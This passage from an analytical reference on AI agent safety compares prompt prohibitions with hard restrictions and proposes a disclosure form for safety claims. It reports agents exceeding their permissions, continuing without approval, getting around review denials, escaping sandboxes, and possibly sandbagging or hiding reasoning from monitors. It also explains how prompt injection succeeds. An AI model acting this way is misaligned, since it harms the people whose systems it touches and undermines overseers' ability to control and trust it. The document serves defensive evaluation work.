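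Support for the second premise comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director at the NCSC, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database lets them mark the typed text as data, which it will then never run. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next word or word fragment from everything in the prompt. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A deputy in this sense is a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks.

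An essay published by O'Reilly illustrates the third premise with an agent that handles a company's purchases. When the agent proposes to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, fixed code compares the amount with a $50,000 limit and discards the action, whatever led the agent to propose it. Comparing two numbers has a definite answer, unlike the open-ended problem of recognising every disguised instruction. The essay requires ordinary code for this check because an attacker could fool a second model in the same way. Baracaldo describes such an attack, which defeated four agents whose access rules were in their prompts and three guard systems that relied on models.

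The premises are well supported, and together they rule out claiming that a model "cannot" do something because its instructions forbid it. They don't rule out a claim about a rate, such as "fewer than one hostile conversation in a thousand ends in a deletion", because that claim doesn't require a guarantee. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how much harm a deletion does. A company that can restore any record from last night's backup might accept it.

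### "Pretty Please" enforcement

Baracaldo sorts rules by whether they are strict or fuzzy, and by whether their enforcement is hard or soft. Hard enforcement is deterministic, like an access check. Soft enforcement depends on a model and isn't guaranteed to succeed. A list of forbidden words is strict, so software can enforce it exactly. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy, so a trained classifier is a reasonable choice.

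She criticizes developers who have a strict rule and could enforce it with a hard restriction, but only ask the model to comply. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, and thinks it is popular because people can put any rule in a prompt with very little effort.

She advises using hard enforcement whenever the rule is precise enough to allow it. The prompt text can stay because it helps the agent choose a suitable plan, but nobody should count it as enforcement. She also counts a model as a single layer of protection, no matter how well trained it is or how many rules its prompt contains, and warns against using a model to guard itself.

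Version A's sentence is a clear example of "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the company could have made the database account read-only instead. The term doesn't apply to an instruction like "Be tactful with bereaved customers", because no permission setting could enforce tact.

Her soft category includes model-based reviewers as well as prohibitions. An agent can't simply ignore a reviewer as it can a prohibition, so the two shouldn't carry the same weight in a safety claim.

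### Four objections

**Some rules cannot be written as code.** The O'Reilly essay concedes this for judgments such as whether an email is a phishing attempt. It proposes limiting the consequences by making actions reversible and sending the serious ones to a person. This works for harmful actions, but less well when the words themselves do the harm, as in the cases Baracaldo mentions of chatbots that drew users into delusional thinking. She accepts soft enforcement there as the best anyone can do. Instructions can help with such rules. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. A claim about this kind of harm has to rest on measured behaviour, because there is little other evidence to support it.

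**Restrictions also fail.** In 2025, researchers showed that planted text could make a Salesforce agent send customer data to an outside address. The address used a domain on Salesforce's trusted list, but the domain's registration had lapsed, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn of systems that check an agent's rights only at start-up and keep relying on the result after it is out of date.

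These failures show that a restriction needs evidence too, but they don't show that an instruction can replace a restriction. An engineer can look up who owns each domain on a list, and removing a lapsed domain closes that gap for every later request. Nobody can inspect a sentence in a prompt that way. But a list loses this advantage if nobody reviews it, and it is then poor support for a safety claim even though fixed code enforces it.

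**Tight restrictions make agents less useful.** David C relays a rule from a discussion on social media that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. The support agent could then do for a customer only what the customer could do alone. The Record notes that the rule's author conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

The O'Reilly essay proposes a milder design, in which the agent requests each right when it needs it and loses that right immediately afterwards. Restrictions can also make an agent more useful. Anthropic's engineers observe that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to live systems. Restrictions still have drawbacks, and sometimes a company will reasonably decide against them. That company accepts a risk, which it should describe as a rate. David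 C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

**A model must act well when a restriction is missing.** GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The assistant's user had asked for neither action and could hardly have fixed the gym's permissions. As agents do more on other people's systems, their users will often be unable to add the missing restrictions.

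After its cybersecurity tests went wrong, Anthropic wrote that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". This is a sensible aim for training, and a model that met it would have spared several organisations a break-in, but newer Claude models still fell short of it in Anthropic's simulated exercises. Good behaviour while a restriction is working is weak evidence of how a model will behave without it. Anyone who wants to rely on the model as a backup therefore has to measure its behaviour with the restriction absent, because that is the only situation in which the backup matters.

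### Models that follow instructions better

The first premise is weaker than it was a year ago. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override instructions from the developer or the system prompt. It also resisted 99.79% of instructions planted in outside content, up from 96.23%.

If attacks were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 18 attempts at 96.23%, and after about 330 at 99.79%. This is a large improvement, but an automated attacker can easily make that many attempts.

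However, repeated attacks are probably not independent. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operating a system through a graphical interface. Without added safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and reached 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would have reached that level after about eight. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so someone who knew only one of these results could have been badly wrong about the other setting.

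OpenAI also qualifies its best results. Six days after publishing the system card, it added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points to outside tests, described in the same document, where Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it.

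A better model changes which risks the support agent's company can reasonably leave to a written rule. If customers tried to talk the agent out of its rule 10,000 times a month and it followed the rule 99.99% of the time, it would fail about once a month. The company could accept that if the failure were an undeserved refund, but probably not if one failure might erase the whole database. In both cases, the company couldn't truthfully say that the agent "cannot" break the rule.

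### Models that find more flaws

A capable model may be able to break infrastructure-level restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

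A sandbox that would have contained a weaker model may therefore not contain this one, so *q* has to be estimated again for each new generation. Anthropic's engineers describe a related trend in which more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

As agents get better at hacking, some restrictions will probably weaken faster than others. An agent that can run any program inside a sandbox can probe much of the software that contains it, while one that can only submit a customer number to a small lookup program has much less to attack. If the company never puts a copy of some data on the agent's systems, the agent can't get that data by breaking into them. The growth in hacking ability is therefore a reason to prefer restrictions that leave little for an agent to attack.

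OpenAI's results suggest that better behaviour could make up for weaker barriers. Astra stayed within its authorised target in the test informed by the Hugging Face incident, and in another test it never tried to get around auto-review after a denial. So *p* appears to have fallen while *q* rose, but nobody has published their product.

The same growth in ability also makes the estimate of *p* less trustworthy. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and includes less incriminating information in it. Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if the model covertly sandbagged, meaning it deliberately underperformed in a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI's findings come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show an ability rather than a tendency. But a claim based on observed behaviour depends on that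 behaviour being genuine, which is harder to check in a more capable model.

### Three positions

The table applies each position to the support agent. The thresholds are invented.

| Position | Who holds it | A claim it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Only restrictions count | Rittenhouse and Johnson; the O'Reilly essay, for actions that code can check | "The agent's database account cannot delete records." |
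| Both count, and restrictions carry the severe harms | Anthropic's engineers, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, David C and, with a difference, Baracaldo | The same claim, plus "In tests, the agent gave misleading advice in fewer than 1 in 500 conversations." |
| Model behaviour is the lasting basis | OpenAI, as an aim | "In tests, the agent attempted a forbidden deletion in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations," even if the account could delete. |

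Rittenhouse and Johnson, whose guidance Help Net Security reports, would reject every tool call that no policy allows. On their view, the company behind version A can report that it wrote an instruction but can't count it as a safeguard. This position is easy to audit, but it lets the company claim almost nothing about bad advice or tactless replies, which may be the support agent's most common failures.

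People who think both kinds of restriction count don't all give them the same roles. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for explicit "do-not-do" rules as well as constraints that agents cannot override, and they would keep agents to low-risk tasks for now. Anthropic's engineers would contain the agent first and then steer the model, so that a hard limit caps the damage. Both approaches start from how bad a failure could be, while Baracaldo starts from how precisely someone can state the rule. The difference matters when a harm is severe but hard to define, as when a chatbot feeds a user's delusions. Baracaldo would accept soft enforcement there, whereas a strict reading of the severity-based approach would mean keeping the chatbot away from vulnerable users.

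AI developers may find it difficult to rely on restrictions to prevent the most severe harms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes it as "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe misalignment that is both undetected and pervasive. If they did, the report rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. This wording suggests that the case for safety depends more on what Anthropic believes about its models than on the safeguards around them.

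OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour. It says the monitors it runs on Astra "cannot replace good alignment" as capabilities increase, and it hopes future models will never trigger them. This position concerns training more than instructions, since a deployer can state what it wants in a system prompt, but training largely determines whether the model complies.

OpenAI has used stricter isolation since the Hugging Face incident, which shows that it doesn't yet act as if behaviour were enough. That caution seems right, because its long-term argument depends on evidence about behaviour that it can't yet fully trust. Until that evidence can be fully trusted, the support agent's company has good reason to take the middle position, basing its claim about deletions on a read-only account and its claims about advice and tone on measured rates.

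## How should reports and safety cases state which constraint a claim depends on?

The support agent's company now has several claims to publish, some based on a restriction and others on measured rates. A customer who reads "the agent cannot delete records" can't tell whether that claim is based on a restriction, a measured rate, or neither. A safety case is meant to show what each claim is based on.

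### From a claim down to its evidence

To build a safety case, a company breaks its main claim into smaller ones until it reaches claims that evidence can support directly. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the main one. The assumptions are claims that the argument relies on but the company hasn't tested. An auditor who doubts the conclusion can point to the part that seems weak.

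For version B, the main claim might be that the agent will not delete or overwrite a customer record. Three smaller claims support it:

1. The agent can reach the database only through one account.
2. That account cannot delete or overwrite records.
3. Nobody will widen the agent's access without repeating the checks.

An engineer's search for other credentials and services supports the first claim, a failed attempt to delete a test record supports the second, and the company's procedure for approving changes supports the third. The company also assumes that the database applies permissions correctly, probably because it trusts the vendor.

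Version A's account can delete records, so its case needs other claims. The test conversations must resemble real ones, the deletion rate in them must be below some limit, and the model and prompt must stay the same. The company must also show that it can tolerate the remaining deletions, for instance because it can restore any record from a backup. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI, relies on training meant to make an agent honest, and one of its four main claims is similarly that the setting where the agent works tolerates some errors.

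The distinction between the two kinds of argument dates from the first papers on the subject. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments by why a catastrophe would not happen: the AI system is unable to cause one, measures around it prevent one, or the system is trustworthy despite being able to cause one. It adds a fourth category, reliance on trusted AI advisers, for much more powerful systems. A restriction is one of the measures around the system, while a prohibition needs an argument that the system is trustworthy.

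"Unable" is a risky word in a safety case because it can mean that an agent lacks either the skill or the access to do something, and the next model may have the skill.

Regulators have begun to ask for some of this information. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. It asks developers of the most capable models to justify why the risks are acceptable, name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and provide the system prompt. But those documents describe a developer's model. The support agent's company uses someone else's model with its own prompt and database, so it has to document the prompt and database itself.

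### What to record for a prohibition

The evidence for a prohibition is a measured propensity, which is meaningful only when reported with the exact prompt and model. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI reports tests in workplace applications such as email and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when it must stop and get the user's approval. A table in the card shows how often agents produced an outcome the user had not wanted.

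| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The same policy reduced unwanted outcomes by 57% in GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 12% in Astra, which had much less room for improvement. Most of the difference between Astra and Sol comes from the model, so someone who saw only Astra's 3.0% rate might give the policy too much credit. Astra sent out data slightly more often with the policy than without it, though this may well be chance. OpenAI labels the version with the policy as the default for users, so a reader can tell which figures are closer to normal use.

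Reports should also state the reasoning effort used in a test. At Astra's launch, OpenAI wrote that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test informed by the Hugging Face incident. The system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort for what appears to be the same test. The launch figure may be an average over several levels of effort. A reader who compared the two numbers without knowing the effort levels could conclude that Sol had become worse.

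When a test involves both a prohibition and a restriction, a single failure rate would hide the difference between them. OpenAI tested what a model does after auto-review has denied an action. The denial blocks the command, which is a restriction, and tells the model not to attempt anything similar, which is a prohibition. Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a poorly configured auto-review set-up. The 5% rate measures how often Sol disobeyed the message, while the 0.3% rate also depends on the gaps in the block. Fixing the configuration could therefore reduce the second rate to zero even if Sol stayed just as disobedient. Astra made no attempts of either kind.

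For its own prohibition, the support agent's company should therefore keep the full system prompt, the model version, the harness, the reasoning effort, the number and type of test conversations, and the raw counts. It should also keep the scoring rule, because Leong's failure rate depended heavily on what counted as a deletion.

### What to record for a restriction

A restriction calls for a configuration record, a test that the block works, and a search for ways around it.

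The record should come from the running system, because a design document describes only the intended system. The two differed in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture. A misconfigured router still gave the models under test a better starting position than AISI had intended. Reviewers can approve a sound design without noticing that one device doesn't follow it.

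To test the block, the engineer makes the forbidden request and checks that it fails. The engineer should also make the same request from an account that is allowed to delete, and check that it succeeds. Otherwise the failure might come from a mistyped record number or an offline database, and the test would pass even with no restriction in place.

The search for other routes is the hardest part, and agents' behavior gives companies a reason to take it seriously. In another test from Astra's system card, models ran into a barrier in their environment, such as an access error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of these situations had low stakes. But an agent that tries to get around an access error will find a forgotten password much sooner than one that stops and reports the problem.

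Capable models can help search for misconfigurations. AISI spent two weeks using several of them on a staging copy of its own research platform. The models found several real problems, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The cost need not be prohibitive, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. That model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, though, so a company using the public version might get less help.

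If a company searches for another route and finds none, it can say "we found no other route", which is a weaker claim than "there is no other route". How much weaker depends on who searched, for how long and with what access, so the company should state those details.

### Four reports from the second half of 2026

Recent safety reports disclose much about their test conditions, but often in scattered places. The table covers four of these reports. The last row is Siren, the Anthropic test in which agents can escape a deliberately weak sandbox.

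| Report | What the agent was told | Permissions | Network access | What was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra's workplace tests | The task, with or without a confirmation policy that the card summarises | "Complex", but not itemised | Not specified for these tests | The confirmation policy, in half of the results |
| AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), with its technical report | The objective and nothing else | No login to the target domains at the start | The simulated network, plus extra reach through the router fault | The models' cyber safeguards and some Windows protections |
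| AISI, August incident report | A cyber challenge, with no rule against using the internet on real people | A virtual machine separate from AISI's other systems | Open internet, on purpose | The developers' cyber classifiers |
| Anthropic, Siren | A routine task, with or without six rules about the boundary | Varied by scenario, with something tempting outside the sandbox | Weak sandboxes inside a hardened one | The usual product safeguards, with auto mode tested separately |

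All four state which safeguards were off, so evaluators evidently regard that as normal practice. They give the least detail about permissions. This matters most for OpenAI's workplace tests, because a reader can't apply the 3.0% to another company's agent without knowing what Astra could have done in the tests. Two agents might have the same rate of unauthorised transactions even if one can spend only $50 and the other can empty an account.

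The system card also shows why one label for a whole document isn't enough. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect its products, so "safeguards disabled" would describe those results accurately. The label would be false for two other results in the card. OpenAI tested answers to teenagers with the protections for under-18s in place, and the company Gray Swan used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled for an outside test of planted instructions. Across 15 attempts per scenario in Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

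The relevant test condition depends on the reader. OpenAI left out its standard developer prompt when it tested whether models mislead users, and explained that all its own products include that prompt. For someone who uses ChatGPT, the tests may overstate how often the product misleads users. The support agent's company writes its own system prompt and wouldn't get OpenAI's, so the test without the prompt is probably closer to its situation.

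AISI's December results have a similar problem, because two different sets of safeguards were missing. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the models' cyber safeguards were off and that the results do not reflect public deployment. That warning matters to anyone who wants to know what an ordinary user could do with Astra. A company that wants to know whether its own network would survive an attack also needs a list of the defenses missing from the simulated network, which Zorz takes from the technical report. The network had automated endpoint protection, but no people or AI responded to alerts. A set of Windows features that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software had no patches from September 2026 onwards.

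Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The comparison is sound, since all three presumably faced the same weakened network. Someone who quotes the result as "Astra can break into a hardened company network" should add the second list. AISI also ordered the models to attack, so their success shows ability but doesn't show how often they would attack without being asked.

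AISI's August report is unusual because it mentions instructions that the agents did not receive, such as one to avoid social engineering. Most reports describe only the prompt that the agents received. When a safety claim depends on a prohibition, the instructions missing from the prompt matter just as much as those in it and are easier to overlook.

### What Anthropic requires of outside evaluators

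After the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. It follows them internally too. They apply when a partner runs cyber evaluations in its own harness or sandbox:

- **Isolation.** The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model itself, and the access keys for it stay outside the sandbox. Someone verifies this before every evaluation.
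- **An attempted escape.** The model under test first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- **A solvable task.** The evaluator confirms that the challenge has a solution, because agents that face an impossible one tend to look elsewhere.
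- **A written scope.** The prompt lists the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, as instructions.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, it alerts a person and ends the exercise.

The practices rightly treat the two kinds of constraint differently. The written scope is a prohibition, and nobody relies on it to keep the network closed. The attempted escape tests a restriction well because ordering the model to get out brings *p* close to 1, so the result mostly reflects *q*. If the model held back, the sandbox would look stronger than it is. The test also covers only the routes that this model could find, which is presumably why Anthropic asks evaluators to use the model they are about to test and to let it try at length.

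Anthropic asks for most of these checks before the evaluation starts, but some faults appear later. In one of its own incidents, the research model's target shut down after 24 hours, so the challenge would have passed a check on the first day and then become impossible. For long runs, evaluators should repeat the checks while the agent works, or have the monitor raise an alarm when a target disappears.

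The list also allows exceptions. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope. A claim that the test is safe then depends on a monitor instead of a closed network. That may be acceptable, but it is a different claim. Readers can't tell which claim is being made unless the evaluator's report states whether the test relied on a monitor or a closed network.

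The practices make tests safer and give the evaluator a record that could go into a report, but none of them requires evaluators to publish the prompt or the configuration. They also don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, such as the support agent's company, although that company could adopt most of them.

### A short disclosure form

The eight-item form below combines the practices above. It was written for this reference, and no standards body has adopted it. A company fills out one form for each claim, because a single document can contain results from several configurations.

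1. **Harm excluded.** What the claim covers, and nearby harms that it doesn't cover.
2. **Constraints by kind.** Each prohibition, restriction and model-based reviewer that the claim depends on.
3. **Who enforces each.** The database, the harness, a person, a second model, or nothing outside the agent's own model.
4. **What the agent was told.** The full prompt, or a summary with a version number.
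5. **What was switched off.** Every safeguard that the product has and the test lacked, and any that the test had and the product lacks.
6. **How someone verified each block.** The test, its date, and the search for other routes.
7. **Results with each layer removed.** Counts of attempts and of successes.
8. **Changes that void the claim.** Events after which the company must repeat the checks or withdraw the claim.

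The seventh item takes the most work, but without it nobody can tell which constraint provides the protection. A company should remove layers only in a test environment with dummy data and a closed network, because an agent can do the most damage when layers are missing.

Here is the form for the three versions of the support agent, with invented results. Version A's deletion rates match those in the earlier risk calculation, and version C runs its command line in a sandbox.

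| Item | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm excluded | None, only a measured rate of lost records | Deletion or overwriting of records, but not disclosure of them | Deletion of records, but not disclosure of them |
| Constraints by kind | One prohibition | One restriction, the read-only account | Two restrictions, the missing delete tool and the sandbox |
| Who enforces each | Nothing outside the model | The database | The harness, which rejects unlisted tools, and the sandbox |
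| What the agent was told | "Never delete customer records" (prompt version 12) | Nothing about deletion | To use the command line for weekly reports |
| What was switched off | The filter that screens incoming email | Nothing | Nothing |
| How someone verified each block | There is no block | Deletion and overwriting failed from the agent's account and worked from an administrator's; a two-day search found no other route | A call to the missing tool failed; the command line could not connect to the database; a two-day search found no stored password |
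| Results with each layer removed | 20 deletions in 1,000 requests for erasure with the rule, 250 without it | 250 attempts in 1,000 requests when the account could delete dummy records | Not tested |
| Changes that void the claim | A new model, harness or prompt | New rights, roles, tools or credentials, or a new server | The same as for version B, plus any change to the sandbox or a more capable model |

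The company can now replace "the agent cannot delete records" with sentences that its evidence supports:

- **Version A:** "We have told the agent not to delete customer records, but it is able to. In 1,000 test conversations in which a customer asked for erasure, it deleted 20 records."
- **Version B:** "The agent's database account cannot delete or overwrite customer records. We tested this on 1 December and found no other way for the agent to do so."
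- **Version C:** "The agent has no delete tool. On 1 December, we confirmed that its command line could not reach the customer database."

Version A's sentence is uncomfortable to publish, because 20 deletions in 1,000 conversations are consistent with a true rate of about 1.2% to 3.1%. The discomfort is useful, since whoever at the company has to sign the sentence may well ask why the account can delete records at all.

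Version B's form shows that the agent tried to delete records in a quarter of the relevant conversations once it had the right to. The claim is still true, because the account blocks every attempt. But the company now knows that nothing else protects the records, so a single mistake in the account's settings could let the agent delete them. Version A's sentence would be easy to add to the prompt as a second layer of protection, as long as nobody rewrites the claim to depend on it.

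If the company had never examined version C's command line, an honest statement would be, "We have removed the delete tool, but we do not know whether the agent can delete records through its command line." Few companies would want to publish that, and they could avoid it by checking the command line, which would take an afternoon.

### Would disclosure help attackers?

Publishing the details of a constraint could help attackers. An attacker who knows the exact wording of a prohibition can write a false exception to match it. On vulnerable models, reworded attacks and an adaptive attacker got past the prompt-based defences that Leong tested. A published list of approved web addresses would similarly show an attacker where to look for a weak one.

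Most of the form is much less sensitive. An attacker gains little from learning that the support agent's account is read-only, since knowing about the limit doesn't remove it. Cryptographers have followed this reasoning since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A prohibition meets this standard less well. A company that fears its safeguard will fail once people can read it has good reason not to rest a severe claim on that safeguard, whether or not it publishes the text.

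The company can also keep two versions of the form. The public version would give each constraint's type, who enforces it, what was off during the tests, the results and the dates. The auditors' version would add the full prompt, the address lists and the details of any gap. Similarly, under the EU's Code of Practice, developers give regulators the full report and can omit from any public summary whatever would weaken their safeguards.

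Disclosing known gaps takes more care, and the usual practice is to fix them first. Before AISI published its August report, it told GitHub what the agents had done there, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users involved. AISI then published the configuration choices that had allowed this. Other evaluators had been making the same choices, so withholding them would have let a common mistake continue.

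One remaining drawback of disclosing that "nothing outside the model" enforces a rule is that attackers learn which products to try first. But they can also find this out by testing the products, which a customer deciding whether to hand over data usually can't do.

### Do configurations change too fast?

A company may change its prompt every week and its model every few months, so a form could be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case where such a change caused trouble. OpenAI addressed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word for it. That seems fair, though results from a developer's own campaign are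 still some evidence.

Fast change is a reason to record the configuration, because an undated claim also becomes outdated, but without anyone noticing. If AISI states which version it tested and OpenAI states which version it launched, readers can at least see that they differ. System cards can also be updated quickly. OpenAI added six dated entries to the change log of Astra's card within four weeks of publication, including one that corrected health scores distorted by a misconfigured evaluation.

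The two kinds of constraint also differ in how much work it takes to keep a claim current. For version B, a script can try to delete a test record after every change and stop the release if the deletion works. The check takes seconds and could run a hundred times a day. But the company would still have to repeat the search for other routes whenever it adds a tool or a credential.

Version A has no such shortcut. The company could run 100 test conversations every night, which would reveal if someone had accidentally dropped the rule from the prompt, because deletions would jump from about 2 to about 25. But if an edit doubled the rate from 2% to 4%, the count would rise only to about 4, which often happens by chance. Detecting that change would take a thousand conversations or more. A company that rewords its prompt every week would therefore need a lot of testing to maintain claims based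 on prohibitions, and might reasonably publish fewer of them.

A change of model alone can void a claim. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges involving unknown flaws in real systems rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra. Version B's account doesn't need retesting after such an upgrade, because the agent cannot run programs against the database. Version C's sandbox does need retesting, because the agent can use the command line to probe the software that contains it.

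Companies should write these triggers down in advance. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk in its cyber tests, and it concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. A line such as "void when the model changes" in the form would have given someone a reason to reopen the question.
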